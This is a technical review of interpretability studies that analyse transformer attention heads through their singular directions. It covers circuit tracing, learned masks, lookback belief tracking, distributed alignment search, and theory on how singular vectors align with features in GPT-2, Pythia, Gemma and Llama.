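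Pythia's circuit for "While Jack and Lewis were commuting to the station, Jack gave a snack to" uses head 4.5 an additional time, to attend from the final "to" to itself. The circuit for a similar sentence about working at a store lacks this step. A plausible explanation is that the commuting sentence contains "to" twice. The automatic descriptions suggest that the head marks the second "to" as a word that comes just before a noun phrase, which would help to distinguish it from the first.

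### What name mover 9.9 receives

To examine the split in GPT-2, Franco and colleagues represented each name order by the circuit with the smallest average distance to the others in its group. They then added up the signals that reached each head and compared the totals between the two circuits. Head 5.9 received almost the same signals in both. Some heads seemed to replace each other, such as 3.2 in one circuit and 4.7 in the other. Head 9.9 was in both circuits, but the signals to its query pointed in partly opposite directions, with a negative cosine similarity.

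The automatic descriptions suggest an explanation for the difference. When the answer is the second name, the representative prompt is "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to". Four heads write a signal at "Kelly" that the pipeline describes as "second item in a parallel pair". Inhibition head 8.6 writes a matching signal at the final "to", and head 9.9 attends to "Kelly" because the two signals match.

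In "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to", the right answer, "Justin", is the first name in the pair. The signals that make attention head 9.9 attend to it have more general descriptions, such as "structural or sequence-completing token". Franco and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 has at least two mechanisms for recognising parallel structure, one specific to the second item and one that matches items between lists more generally.

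The steering experiments of Merullo and colleagues suggest a simpler possibility, that GPT-2 uses the same channel with opposite signs for the two name orders. In those experiments, the sign of head 8.10's output along one direction was enough to determine which name head 9.9 avoided. If GPT-2 does work this way, the signals to 9.9's query for the two orders should have a negative cosine similarity, and they did.

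However, a change of sign would not explain the keys. If head 9.9 used one pair of directions for both orders, the signals at the two correct names should also point in opposite directions, but their cosine similarity was close to zero. Perhaps the name order changes what the early heads write at the names, which would support the idea of two mechanisms. The totals could also hide a sign change, because they include signals required for both prompts. For example, five feedforward layers and head 0.8 mark "Justin" as a proper noun, and the same layers do this for "Kelly". Separating these possibilities would require reversing individual signals and checking whether head 9.9 switched to the other name.

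Either way, the result adds to the original account of IOI, in which the inhibition heads steer 9.9 away from the repeated name. On the prompt about Jack and Kelly, the trace suggests that the inhibition heads also attract 9.9 towards a position, and that the earlier heads have already marked which name is in that position.

### The same heads in four languages

If name order and wording can change the signals within English, a change of language might change them more. Franco and colleagues wrote four new wordings for the task in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese, with names suited to each language. They traced 800 prompts in Gemma-2 2B and in mGPT, a multilingual model. Mostly the same heads and feedforward layers were active in all four languages. When they included singular directions in the comparison, Gemma's circuits grouped by language. They take this to mean that Gemma reuses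 its components but sends language-specific signals between them.

They then asked whether more closely related languages have more similar circuits. For each of the six language pairs, they matched 142 to 193 pairs of prompts by wording and name order and averaged the distances between their circuits. They compared these averages with measures from URIEL+, a database of differences between languages. In Gemma, the circuit distances correlated strongly with differences in syntax and ancestry, but not significantly with differences in sound systems or geography.

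Six pairs are very little evidence for a correlation, and they are not independent, since each language appears in three of them. Spanish, French and Portuguese are Romance languages and English is not, so the correlation could come almost entirely from the difference between the three pairs that include English and the three that don't. Translations also differ in length, which changes token positions and, in Gemma, the division among singular directions. The grouping by language is therefore better supported than the link to linguistic ancestry. Testing that link properly would require several language families, with more than one language from each.

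### Where a trace has to stop

When ACC++ identifies a feedforward layer as the cause of a head's attention, it cannot trace back through that layer, because the method relies on the QK matrix and a feedforward layer doesn't have one. The trace shows what the layer wrote but not what it responded to.

Gemma correctly completes "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the trace, feedforward layer 17 writes a signal at "is" that leads head 18.5 to attend to "Dallas". The signal's description mentions geographic associations. The head then moves "Austin" to the end of the sentence. The trace identifies the head and the signal that directed it, but doesn't explain how layer 17 came to write that signal.

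Feedforward layers can also supply most of the answer directly. In another test, Franco and colleagues gave Gemma an English sentence that ended in "a book and a card", followed by the start of its French translation. Gemma gave "carte" a probability of 99%, which fell to about 8% without the English sentence. When the researchers traced "carte", they found two heads, 18.6 and 19.1, that attend from the last French word, "une", to "card". These heads did not appear in the trace for the runner-up, "lettre", so they are good candidates for the step that uses the English word. Together they supplied 19% of the total contribution to the score for "carte" in the trace, while four feedforward layers supplied 67%.

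## Learning which singular directions a task uses

ACC++ selects directions by their effect on one head's attention, using a single forward pass. A direction selected this way may not help the model answer, as the odd results for head 9.6 showed. Two studies from 2025 instead select singular directions by their effect on the model's output. Both train a mask, a list of numbers between 0 and 1 that determines how much of each direction to keep, but only one takes its directions from the model's weights.

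### A mask over every matrix in GPT-2 small

In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) apply the SVD to the QK and OV matrices of every head and to the input and output matrices of every feedforward layer. They absorb the bias terms in the same way as Franco and Crovella. A QK matrix then has 64 directions with non-zero singular values, and an OV matrix has 65. GPT-2 small has about 37,000 such directions across all the matrices.

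Each direction gets a mask value $m_k$. For the OV and feedforward matrices, the masked output is

$$\sum_k \sigma_k \Big[\big(m_k\,x + (1-m_k)\,x_{\text{corrupt}}\big)\cdot u_k\Big]\, v_k$$

where $x$ is the matrix's normal input and $x_{\text{corrupt}}$ is its input on a slightly altered prompt with a different answer. A direction with a mask value of 1 works as usual. At 0 it still writes to the residual stream, but what it writes comes from the altered prompt.

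In the QK matrices, however, a closed direction drops out of the attention score. Ahmad and colleagues found no good way to substitute the altered prompt here. A head has only one softmax, so the scores from the two prompts would interfere, and training might close a useful direction because the altered prompt happened to give a similar score.

The researchers freeze GPT-2's weights and train all the masks together to minimise

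$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{KL}\big[\,p(y \mid x)\,\|\,p_m(y \mid x)\,\big] + \lambda \sum_k m_k$$

The first part is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the masked model's predictions are from the original model's and is zero when they are identical. The second part is a penalty, scaled by λ, for every direction left open. Ahmad and colleagues set λ to 0.00015, so a fully open direction is worth keeping only if closing it would raise the divergence by more than this amount.

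Training can mask out a QK direction without raising the loss if softmax cancels everything that direction adds to the scores. But because the objective does not measure differences in attention weights, a masked head could also attend to different tokens from the original head without changing the loss, as long as the model's predictions stayed the same.

### How many directions remain

Ahmad and colleagues trained on 1,000 to 2,000 prompts for each of three tasks (IOI, Greater-Than and Gender Pronoun) and set aside separate prompts for validation and testing. In the table, a direction counts as kept if its mask value is above 0.01, and the numbers in brackets are estimates based on the ranks of the matrices.

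| Task | Directions kept | KL divergence | Accuracy, masked and full model | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 8.7% (3,200) | 0.21 | 70% and 79% | 77% |
| Greater-Than | 4.8% (1,800) | 0.23 | Not reported | 33% |
| Gender Pronoun | 3.2% (1,200) | 0.13 | 75% and 77% | 86% |

Exact match appears to be the share of prompts on which the two models predict the same token. The pronoun result is good, but accuracy on IOI falls by nine percentage points. The paper's claim of minimal impact is hard to accept for Greater-Than, since the models agree on only a third of the prompts. Each prompt has many correct years, so the masked model may often choose a different correct one, but we can't tell without an accuracy figure.

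The paper also reports about 99% sparsity for each task. That figure includes directions whose singular values were zero from the start, such as the 705 that a QK matrix could never use, so the percentages in the table are more informative.

The result means that a small share of GPT-2's directions is enough to carry the information that distinguishes the original prompt from the altered one. It does not show that GPT-2 can do IOI with 91% of its directions deleted, because outside the QK matrices, closed directions still supply whatever the two prompts have in common, including the grammar of the sentence and the fact that a name should come next. Many of the open directions are also only partly open, so the masked model has rescaled some terms as well as removed others.

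According to Ahmad and colleagues, the learned masks had much lower KL divergence than masks that kept random directions or the directions with the largest singular values. This comparison is the most important control for the method, but the appendix they cite for the numbers has no table of it.

### Several jobs in one head

The masks were most open in heads from the 2022 IOI circuit, especially the name movers and their backups. Ahmad and colleagues examined what individual QK directions, numbered from one, contributed to the attention scores in head 9.6. The first direction strongly favours the first token of the prompt, whatever the task. The seventh adds an average of 3.5 points for names and subtracts 4.4 for verbs such as "went" and "gave". The 28th also favours names, usually more strongly at the first mention. In one example, "Kevin" scores 5.2 the first time and 2.1 the second.

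They conclude that the head carries out several independent computations. The first direction is convincingly separate from the other two, because attending to the first token by default is a different job from finding names. The seventh and 28th are harder to separate. The SVD forces them to be at right angles to each other, and a head responding to a single "name" feature between them would produce much the same scores. Both terms also feed into one sum before the softmax. Showing that they are independent would require removing each one and finding a different effect on the head's attention.

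In head 9.9, the 16th direction scores repeated names an average of 2.31 points lower than their first mentions. The lower score would steer the head away from "John", so this direction could be where the inhibition heads' signal takes effect, but the researchers did not test whether those heads write along it. In head 10.0, the 20th direction favours the correct name on 54–59% of prompts. The researchers interpret this as a partial bias towards the right answer, although it is only slightly above the 50% expected by chance.

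A mask identifies a set of directions that is sufficient for the task, but the original model may well use some of the directions the mask closes. In the Greater-Than task, for example, several directions in head 9.1 pick out the end of the first year, which the model needs for the comparison. The 31st gives it the highest score on every prompt, and the 26th does so on 91% of prompts. Training left the 31st fully open and closed the 26th almost completely. When directions do similar work, the penalty encourages training to close the ones the task doesn't need.

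### Directions for "he" and "she"

The pronoun task, in which GPT-2 completes sentences such as "So David is a really great friend, isn't", shows most clearly why it helps to select directions by their effect. Each OV direction pushes the output towards a fixed set of words, and the prompt determines only the strength and sign of the push. Direction 11.7.0 (numbered from zero again) promotes "her", "herself" and "She" and has a singular value of 22.07, but training closed it. Its average activation is nearly the same on masculine prompts (0.755) as on feminine ones (0.774), so it does almost nothing to distinguish them. Direction 10.9.0 promotes similar words with a singular value of only 9.15, but its activation changes from −0.273 to 0.652, and training left it fully open.

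Ahmad and colleagues then replaced the activations of the gender-related directions with their averages for the other gender. They added the resulting change to the residual stream just before the output to measure how these directions affect the answer directly, rather than through later heads.

| Size of the change | "He" predictions that became "she" | "She" predictions that became "he" |
|---|---|---|
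| Natural size | 83.5% | 4.7% |
| Doubled | 100% | 67% |
| Five times | 100% | 100% |

These results are good evidence that the directions can control the pronoun. The paper's summary reports that the interventions flip predictions with perfect accuracy, but this is true only after amplification. At their natural size, the interventions barely changed the predictions for feminine prompts, so either the model must use other evidence for "she" or these directions must miss part of the signal. The researchers did not test equally large changes along random directions.

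### Tracking beliefs in a 70-billion-parameter model

*Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) uses a mask to find what attention heads match in a model more than 500 times the size of GPT-2 small. In the paper's stories, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla then fills a cup with coffee. The model must say what one of them believes a container holds, or answer "unknown" if that person could not have seen it filled.

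The researchers hypothesize that the model labels each character, object and drink as the first or second of its kind. The model stores one copy of the character's and object's labels, called the address, at the drink's token, and another, called the pointer, at the final token of the question. A head's query contains the pointer and its key contains the address, so when they match, the head attends to the drink's token and copies the information stored there. The researchers call this a lookback. The first lookback retrieves the drink's label, and a second uses that label to find the drink itself.

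To isolate the subspace that holds one of these labels, they work at a single layer and token position:

1. Run the model on 500 stories and store the residual stream vectors.
2. Apply the SVD to the matrix of stored vectors, which gives at most 500 perpendicular directions.
3. Train a mask over these directions on 80 pairs of stories, with another 80 pairs for validation.
4. Round each mask value to 0 or 1, and build the projection $P$ onto the directions that remain.
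5. Replace only that part of the original vector $h_o$ with the same part of the counterfactual vector $h_c$:

$$h_{\text{new}} = P\,h_c + (I - P)\,h_o$$

The training objective raises the logit of the answer that the hypothesis predicts after the swap, and adds a penalty for each direction kept.

These singular vectors come from the SVD of stored activations, while those in the earlier sections come from the SVD of a QK matrix and are directions that one head can read, even if a prompt doesn't use them. The activation vectors are the directions along which the residual stream is largest on a particular set of stories. Attention heads may not read these directions, so connecting the subspace to heads takes a separate step.

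The main test moves the final token's vector from a counterfactual story into the original story. Suppose the answer to the original story is "coffee", its second drink, and the answer to the counterfactual story is "tea", its first drink. If the vector holds a pointer to the first drink, the swap should produce "beer", the first drink in the original story. That result would be hard to get by accident, because "beer" isn't the answer to either story. Prakash and colleagues observed it consistently in Llama-3-70B-Instruct when they patched the final token at layers 34 to 52. After layer 56, the same swap produced "tea" in all 80 cases, as expected if the model has already fetched the word by then. The effects appeared both when they swapped the whole vector and when they swapped only the chosen subspace.

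Prakash and colleagues call the subspaces low-rank but do not report how many directions the masks kept. A mask that kept nearly all 500 would behave almost like a swap of the whole vector. They also report no comparison with masks that keep the same number of random directions. The layer-by-layer results strongly support the lookback account but are much weaker evidence that the information occupies only a few dimensions. In Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, they tested only whole vectors because the subspace experiments would have taken too much computation.

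### Matching heads to the subspace

To find the heads that read the pointer, Prakash and colleagues rescale the columns of a layer's query matrix to length one, project them onto the subspace, and measure the size of each head's part:

$$n_i = \big\|\tilde{W}_Q^{(i)} S\big\|_F$$

Here $\tilde{W}_Q^{(i)}$ contains the rescaled query weights of head $i$, and the columns of $S$ are the directions the mask kept. This resembles Merullo and colleagues' composition score for single terms, but uses a learned subspace instead of the direction an earlier head writes in. For the drink itself, the value matrix replaces the query matrix, because the aim there is to find what a head copies.

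In both cases, the heads that matched best were in the later layers, where the patching experiments had located the second lookback. The measure shows that a head's query could pick up the pointer, but it does not cover the other half of the attention score, which is whether the head's key matches the address. The researchers also did not disable the highest-scoring heads or compare their scores with those for a random subspace, so these heads are only candidates for the lookback.

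### Learning the directions themselves

A mask can only choose from the directions the SVD supplies. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which also learns the directions. The researcher first writes a simple algorithm that might describe the model's computation. DAS then rotates a hidden vector into new coordinates, replaces some of them with their values from a counterfactual input, and rotates the vector back. With the model's weights frozen, gradient descent adjusts the rotation to make the output after each swap match what the algorithm predicts. The share of swaps for which the two match is the interchange intervention accuracy.

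Geiger and colleagues illustrate the need for a rotation with a network that has two inputs and two hidden neurons. It outputs "true" only if both inputs are 1, and its first layer rotates them by 20 degrees:

$$h_1 = 0.94\,x_1 - 0.34\,x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34\,x_1 + 0.94\,x_2$$

The answer is "true" when $h_1 + h_2$ exceeds 1.8. For the input (0, 1) the sum is 0.6, so the answer is "false". Replacing the first input's value with its value from (1, 1) should make the answer "true". But copying the neuron $h_1$ from (1, 1) gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the answer is still "false", because each neuron mixes the two inputs. If the researcher rotates the vector back by 20 degrees before the swap, the sum becomes 1.88 and the answer is "true".

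DAS achieved 100% interchange intervention accuracy on two tasks with small networks and a fine-tuned language model. But perfect accuracy does not guarantee that a subspace has been interpreted correctly. In one of these results, a subspace that seemed to represent whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal", turned out to consist of separate representations of the two words.

| Method | Source of the directions | What training adjusts | Training target |
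|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmad and colleagues | Model weights | About 37,000 mask values | The full model's predictions |
| Prakash and colleagues | Activations at one layer and token | A mask over at most 500 directions | The answer the hypothesis predicts |
| DAS | Training itself | The directions | The answer the hypothesis predicts |

When a feature lies at an angle to the singular directions, DAS can represent it with one direction, whereas a mask has to keep every singular direction along which the feature has a component. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of masks and suggest letting the directions shift slightly during training. However, singular directions come from the weights and stay the same across tasks, while DAS learns each direction for a particular task and hypothesis. For example, the first singular direction of head 9.6 favours the opening token on both IOI and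 Greater-Than prompts, and its role in the two tasks can be compared without any training.

With DAS, the researcher must also choose the size of the subspace. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) replaces the manual search for a size with a learned mask over the rotated coordinates. *Beyond the Readout* (2026) starts DAS from random directions within the principal components that explain 90% of the variance in the activations, and compares subspaces of 16, 22 and 32 dimensions.

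Neither of the two singular-vector studies directly compares masks with DAS, but such a comparison would be fairly easy to set up. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, already evaluates DAS alongside learned masks over principal components, individual neurons and sparse autoencoder features. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a way to score the result for any of these feature types.

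### Counterfactual prompts and the risk of overfitting

Training a mask requires altered prompts, which the methods based on a single forward pass do not need. Ahmad and colleagues use an altered version of each prompt, and the alteration determines what the masks can find, as in activation patching. If an OV or feedforward direction behaves the same way on both versions, training will mask it out, however much the model depends on it. Prakash and colleagues also need a complete hypothesis about the algorithm, because they derive their training target from it.

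Ahmad and colleagues ran all their experiments on one GPU, so the computation is manageable for a small model, but each new task requires new masks. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* avoids training by measuring how much each singular direction of GPT-2's feedforward weights contributes to the predictions. The paper claims this is orders of magnitude more efficient than methods that require training.

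A more serious concern is that a mask may fit the prompts instead of the model's general method. This risk is greatest for DAS. Specifying a 16-dimensional subspace of Llama's 8,192-dimensional residual stream takes about 131,000 numbers, so training can easily find a direction that produces the right output through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. A mask over 500 fixed directions has far less freedom. The masks of Ahmad and colleagues still have 37,000 adjustable values, with only 1,000 training prompts for IOI. But the masks are trained to match a full distribution over GPT-2's vocabulary on each prompt, which constrains them much more than a single right answer would.

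The test prompts can reveal a mask that memorised particular sentences, but because they come from the same datasets as the training prompts, they can't reveal one that depends on features shared by all the sentences in a dataset. Franco and colleagues found that GPT-2's IOI circuits change with the order of the names, so a single mask for the whole task probably combines directions that the model uses on different prompts.

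The most informative check comes from Prakash and colleagues, who repeated part of their work on BigToM, an existing set of more varied stories about beliefs. The pointer to the answer again appeared at the final token, at layers 33 to 51, and the answer appeared after layer 59, both close to the ranges for the original stories. But the subspaces were significantly different. Llama may store the same kind of label in different directions for different kinds of text, or each mask may have picked up directions specific to its own stories. Using the subspace learned from one dataset for swaps in the other's stories would help distinguish these explanations, but the researchers leave the question to future work.

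## Why singular directions might match a model's features

Searching a head's singular directions works well only if the features the head responds to lie close to those directions. The tracing and masking studies relied on this match without explaining it. In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco and colleagues looked for an explanation using several proofs, a small model whose features they could observe, and indirect tests in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M.

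Here, a feature is a direction that consistently stands for the same thing and plays some role in the model's computation. Singular vector–feature alignment means a feature has a high cosine similarity with one of an attention head's singular directions. A cosine similarity of 1 means two vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. A feature with several dimensions can also be aligned, if a few singular directions span it.

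### The conflict with superposition

The singular directions on each side of a head are at right angles to each other, but a model's features probably aren't. According to the superposition hypothesis, which Merullo and colleagues credit to a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues, models encode linear features that interfere with one another. This interference is unavoidable when there are more features than dimensions.

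It would therefore be surprising if even one feature matched a singular direction, and more surprising if several did in the same head. But a head may need only a few of the model's features. Those few could be at right angles to each other while the rest share the remaining dimensions. Franco and colleagues built their toy model to see whether training produces this arrangement.

### A toy model with visible features

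The toy model starts with an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. The input is a list of feature strengths $f_i$. Each feature is either absent, with a strength of 0, or present with a random strength between 0 and 1. The autoencoder learns a direction $w_i$ for every feature and adds them up to make a token vector, from which it tries to recover the strengths:

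$$x = \sum_i f_i\, w_i, \qquad f' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top x + b)$$

The columns of $W$ are the feature directions, $b$ is a learned bias, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

Franco and colleagues added an attention head that compares one destination token with several source tokens. They specified what it should attend to with a table of targets $T_{ij}$:

$$\text{target score} = \sum_{i,j} T_{ij}\, f_i^{(d)} f_j^{(s)}$$

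If $T_{01}$ is 1 and every other entry is 0, the head should attend when feature 0 is in the destination token and feature 1 is in the source token. Training compares the head's attention weights with those the target scores would produce. It also penalises reconstruction errors, so both the features and the QK matrix can change.

Without the head, 20 features in ten dimensions formed ten opposite pairs. Opposite features share a dimension efficiently because when one is present, the other's reconstructed strength is negative and ReLU sets it to zero. Franco and colleagues then trained the model with a head that had to detect one pair of features, $w_0$ and $w_1$. The head's QK matrix had a single large singular value, whose query direction matched $w_0$ and whose key direction matched $w_1$. Both features were also now at right angles to the other 18, which shared the remaining eight dimensions.

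Singular directions match the features because the head's task is to give $w_0$ a large score against $w_1$ and other destination features small ones. Each destination feature's score against $w_1$ is its dot product with $\Omega w_1$, so $\Omega w_1$ tends to point towards $w_0$. By the same reasoning, $\Omega^\top w_0$ points towards $w_1$. Applying $\Omega$ and then $\Omega^\top$ therefore turns $w_1$ into a multiple of itself, so $w_1$ is a singular vector of $\Omega$.

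A larger run used 100 features in 50 dimensions, and the head had to detect 20 pairs. The targets declined steadily from 26 for the first pair to 7 for the last. All 40 features in these pairs aligned with singular directions, and the singular values followed the order of the targets. If those 40 features were also at right angles to each other, the other 60 had to fit into ten dimensions.

The declining targets matter because two equally important pairs of features could have equal singular values, and the SVD would then not single out either pair. Rotating the two query directions and the two key directions by the same amount would give an equally valid decomposition. If the values are only close, the directions are sensitive to small changes in the matrix. A real head that depends about equally on several features might therefore have singular directions that mix them, even if the features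 are at right angles.

In another run, with four pairs, the first query-side singular direction moved towards a feature that barely changed, reaching its final position around step 1,500 of 10,000. The second direction moved until about step 4,000, and then the second feature shifted abruptly. So the head and the features adapt to each other. The features probably adapt because moving to right angles reduces reconstruction errors.

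Alignment was almost perfect across five random starting points, with average similarities of at least 0.997. It also held up when the number of features and source tokens changed. It broke down when features became too rare. When each feature was present in only 2% of tokens, only one of the four pairs still matched its expected directions, which Franco and colleagues attribute to a shortage of examples. Many features of real text appear in fewer than 2% of tokens, although a language model also trains on far more data.

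### What the proofs establish

The proofs start with a single important pair, $x_1$ in the destination token and $y_1$ in the source token. Let the columns of $X$ and $Y$ be all the features that can appear in each token, and let $G_X = XX^\top$ and $G_Y = YY^\top$, which measure how the features are spread over the dimensions. After ideal training, the QK matrix is

$$\Omega^* = \alpha\,(G_X^{-1}x_1)(G_Y^{-1}y_1)^\top$$

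where $\alpha$ is a positive constant. It has one non-zero singular value, and its query direction is proportional to $G_X^{-1}x_1$, which generally differs from $x_1$.

For example, suppose the destination features are $x_1 = (1, 0)$ and $x_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$. The formula gives the direction $(0.8, -0.6)$, which is at right angles to $x_2$, so $x_2$ no longer affects the score. Its cosine similarity with $x_1$ is only 0.8. The singular direction is the best detector for $x_1$, but it has to tilt away from $x_1$ to avoid responding to $x_2$, which overlaps with $x_1$. Multiplying the singular direction by $G_X$ recovers $x_1$, up to its length.

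If the features are spread evenly over all dimensions, $G_X$ and $G_Y$ are multiples of the identity matrix, so the tilt disappears and the singular directions match the features exactly. The opposite pairs in the toy model are spread evenly in this way.

The proof that training leads to this matrix has three steps:

1. The training loss reaches its minimum only when the head's attention weights equal the target weights on every input.
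2. If two sets of softmax weights are equal, the underlying scores can differ only by a constant that is the same for every source token.
3. Random combinations of features eventually test every direction in the destination token and every difference between source tokens. Only a matrix identical to the target matrix can pass all these tests.

This proof makes the strong assumption that the target weights come from a head that already has the matrix $\Omega^*$. It shows that no other matrix would do equally well, but it assumes the single pair of directions. The paper's informal version of the theorem has a target score of 1 when both features are present and 0 otherwise. When there are more features than dimensions, generally no QK matrix can produce these scores. For example, if $x_2$ is the opposite of $x_1$, a token that contains $x_2$ must lower any score that $x_1$ raises. The toy experiments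 take their targets directly from the feature strengths, so they are better evidence that alignment arises without being assumed.

A second theorem covers features that are almost evenly spread. Franco and colleagues write $G_X = \frac{N}{D}(I + E_X)$ for $N$ features in $D$ dimensions, so the size of $E_X$ measures how uneven the spread is. The theorem applies when this size is below 1/2 for both tokens, and it gives an upper limit on the angle between the feature and the singular direction. The limit is about 15 degrees when the size is 0.05 for both tokens and about 52 degrees when it is 0.1. Above roughly 0.11, the theorem allows any angle.

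The theorem doesn't apply to GPT-2, whose unevenness is far outside this range. Franco and colleagues measured it at between 10 and 55, depending on the layer, using the directions of a sparse autoencoder as stand-ins for features. A value of 10 means that the most crowded direction contains 11 times its even share.

The conference version of the paper, published at ICML 2026, adds an experiment on this problem. Franco and colleagues froze the toy model's features, made them increasingly uneven, and trained only the head. Even near the highest level of unevenness found in GPT-2, the average cosine similarity stayed above 0.75, which they consider good. But a similarity of 0.75 means an angle of 41 degrees, with 44% of the feature's squared length outside the singular direction. Correcting for the tilt with $G_X$ improved the match considerably.

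The exact formula helps explain why alignment persists so far outside the theorem's range. Suppose one crowded direction contains 56 times its even share, the other directions have equal shares, and a quarter of a feature's squared length lies along the crowded direction. The head barely responds to that part, because so many other features share it, and responds mainly to the remaining three-quarters. The singular direction would still have a cosine similarity of about 0.87 with the feature. But a feature that lies mostly along the crowded direction could have a much lower similarity.

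A third theorem assumes that the first pair of features already matches the head's leading singular directions, and adds a penalty for overlap between the two source features, $y_1$ and $y_2$. If some choice of the second pair gives the lowest possible attention loss while keeping $y_2$ at right angles to $y_1$, then every choice that minimizes the attention loss plus the penalty must do the same. This is because an overlapping choice can't have a lower attention loss, and the penalty increases its total loss.

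This theorem supports the movement seen in the toy model, but only for two features competing for space. In a real model, keeping one pair of features apart may push others closer together, and the theorem doesn't determine which features get the space.

### More feature pairs than dimensions

A head can represent only as many separate pairs as it has dimensions (64 in GPT-2 small). Franco and colleagues tested this limit by giving a toy head five dimensions and between five and ten pairs. The most important pairs kept their own singular directions, while the least important ones mostly shared the direction with the smallest singular value. The head could not distinguish the pairs that shared that direction, and it could mistakenly match a query feature from one pair with a key feature from another. A head with ten dimensions and up to 20 pairs behaved similarly.

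Franco and colleagues emphasise that most singular directions still correspond to one feature, but many features may not have their own direction. With ten feature pairs and five dimensions, about four pairs would each have their own direction and the other six would share the fifth. A researcher who found the four clean directions could miss most of what the head detects. This could be a serious problem for heads such as duplicate-token head 3.0, which has to compare the identities of many different words.

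The toy model also has only one head, while each layer of GPT-2 small has 12 that read the same residual stream. If each head used its 64 query-side directions for features that no other head used, and all those features were at right angles, they would fill all 768 dimensions of the stream and leave no room for separate key-side features or anything else. Unless heads share features or use only a few of their directions, their features can't all be as neatly separated as those in the toy model.

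### Sparser scores as Pythia learns

The features of a real language model are unknown, so Franco and colleagues tested for alignment indirectly. If each feature lies along one singular direction, a token pair with few relevant features should produce few large terms. In the toy model, a few terms became large relative to the rest during training, most strongly when only one relevant pair was present. When no relevant features were present, the terms stayed much more even in size.

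The researchers split relative attention, the chosen token's score minus the average of the others, into its terms $t_k$ and measured sparsity with a formula from neuroscience:

$$S = \frac{\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_k |t_k|\right)^2}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_k t_k^2}$$

The measure equals 1 when all $n$ terms have the same size and $1/n$ when only one is non-zero. With 64 terms, it is 0.06 if four are equal and non-zero and the other 60 are zero. If all the singular values were equal and the coordinates were independent draws from a normal distribution, it would be about 0.4.

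They applied it to 12 heads that earlier work had linked to IOI, at 130 checkpoints from Pythia-160M's training. The average fell during training much as it had in the toy model, although some heads were much less sparse than others. By the end of training, one to four singular directions were typically enough to account for a head's relative attention. The number was also low for most heads in the trained GPT-2 small across 128 IOI prompts.

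As in the tracing studies, the selection rule could have kept these counts low. The decline in $S$ is more convincing because its formula doesn't select terms. But the Pythia experiment measured changes over training in 12 heads on a single prompt, about Simon giving Andrew a basketball. Other text might produce a different pattern.

Some details also fit the toy model poorly. In Pythia, the largest terms often came from directions with some of the smallest singular values. Franco and colleagues use this to argue, fairly, that a few dominant singular values did not cause the sparsity. In the toy model, however, the most important features had the largest singular values, and in an overloaded head the directions with the smallest singular values mixed several features. The terms that matter most in Pythia could therefore come from the directions most likely to combine several features. Alternatively,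 the IOI features may not be the most important ones for these heads in general.

The size of the terms is another reason for caution. They were around one at the start of training, but by the end several later heads had terms in the thousands, both positive and negative. The cause may be a source token with an extremely long vector, which would dominate the average that relative attention subtracts. The terms could then be sparse because that one vector lies along a few singular directions, regardless of which features the attended token contains.

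### What the rotation control can rule out

Franco and colleagues checked whether the sparsity came from the singular values alone by keeping the values and randomly rotating the query-side and key-side directions. The rotated matrices did not become sparser over training, so the sparsity depends on how the head's directions line up with the token vectors.

The random rotation changes the attention scores as well as the directions. The rotated matrix should not be expected to favour the token that the original head attended to, so the control compares a working head with one that no longer works. The rotation would also remove sparsity caused by a single unusually long vector, since that vector would no longer line up with any particular direction. The control is strong evidence against an explanation based only on singular values, but weaker evidence that the original directions are features.

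Weight-only analyses that rely on singular values have a separate problem, because structure in the weights can change without affecting what a network does. In *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026) replaced individual layers of trained networks with their initial or new random weights. Some replacements barely affected accuracy but moved a popular measure of training quality, based on the distribution of squared singular values, far outside its supposedly good range. They did not study singular directions, so their result doesn't contradict alignment.

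A more direct objection is that the singular directions depend on the scale of each coordinate, while the attention score doesn't. Take this QK matrix for a head with two dimensions:

$$\Omega = \begin{bmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{bmatrix}$$

If we halve the first coordinate of every query-side token vector and double the first row of $\Omega$, every score stays the same. The new matrix has 4 and 2 in its first row, and its SVD is different. In the last row of the table, the destination and source tokens were both $(1, 1)$ before this change.

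| | Before rescaling | After rescaling, in the old coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Leading query direction, as what the head measures | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.76, 0.65) |
| The same direction, as what a component would write | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.98, 0.21) |
| Terms in a score of 6 | 6 and 0 | 5.74 and 0.26 |

The first two rows differ because translating a direction back into the old coordinates requires halving its first entry if the direction is used to measure a vector, but doubling it if the direction is a vector that a component has written. The direction turned by only about four degrees as a detector, but by 33 degrees as a proposed feature. The larger change matters here because alignment is a claim about features.

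The rotation control does not address this objection. A random rotation would usually destroy the sparsity of this score, but both coordinate systems in the table preserve it. Sparsity can therefore show that the usual singular directions are better than random ones without showing that they are better than the singular directions from another reasonable scale.

A researcher cannot choose the scale of each coordinate in GPT-2's residual stream completely freely. Layer normalisation depends on the ordinary length of each token vector, so stretching one coordinate generally changes the model's output. Scale can be moved exactly between layer normalisation's learned scaling factors and the weights that follow, but folding those factors into the weights before the SVD removes this ambiguity. A uniform change of scale is also harmless because it leaves every singular direction unchanged. *Gathered,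 Not Admitted* (2026) describes a way to multiply the whole residual stream by a different positive number at each layer while computing the same function, although this requires a slight change to the architecture.

Training may also favour the usual coordinates. For instance, a penalty on large weights is higher for the network with the doubled row than for the original. These reasons suggest that the ordinary scale has some significance, but they don't show that the model spreads its features evenly in it, and the measurements in GPT-2 suggest that it doesn't.

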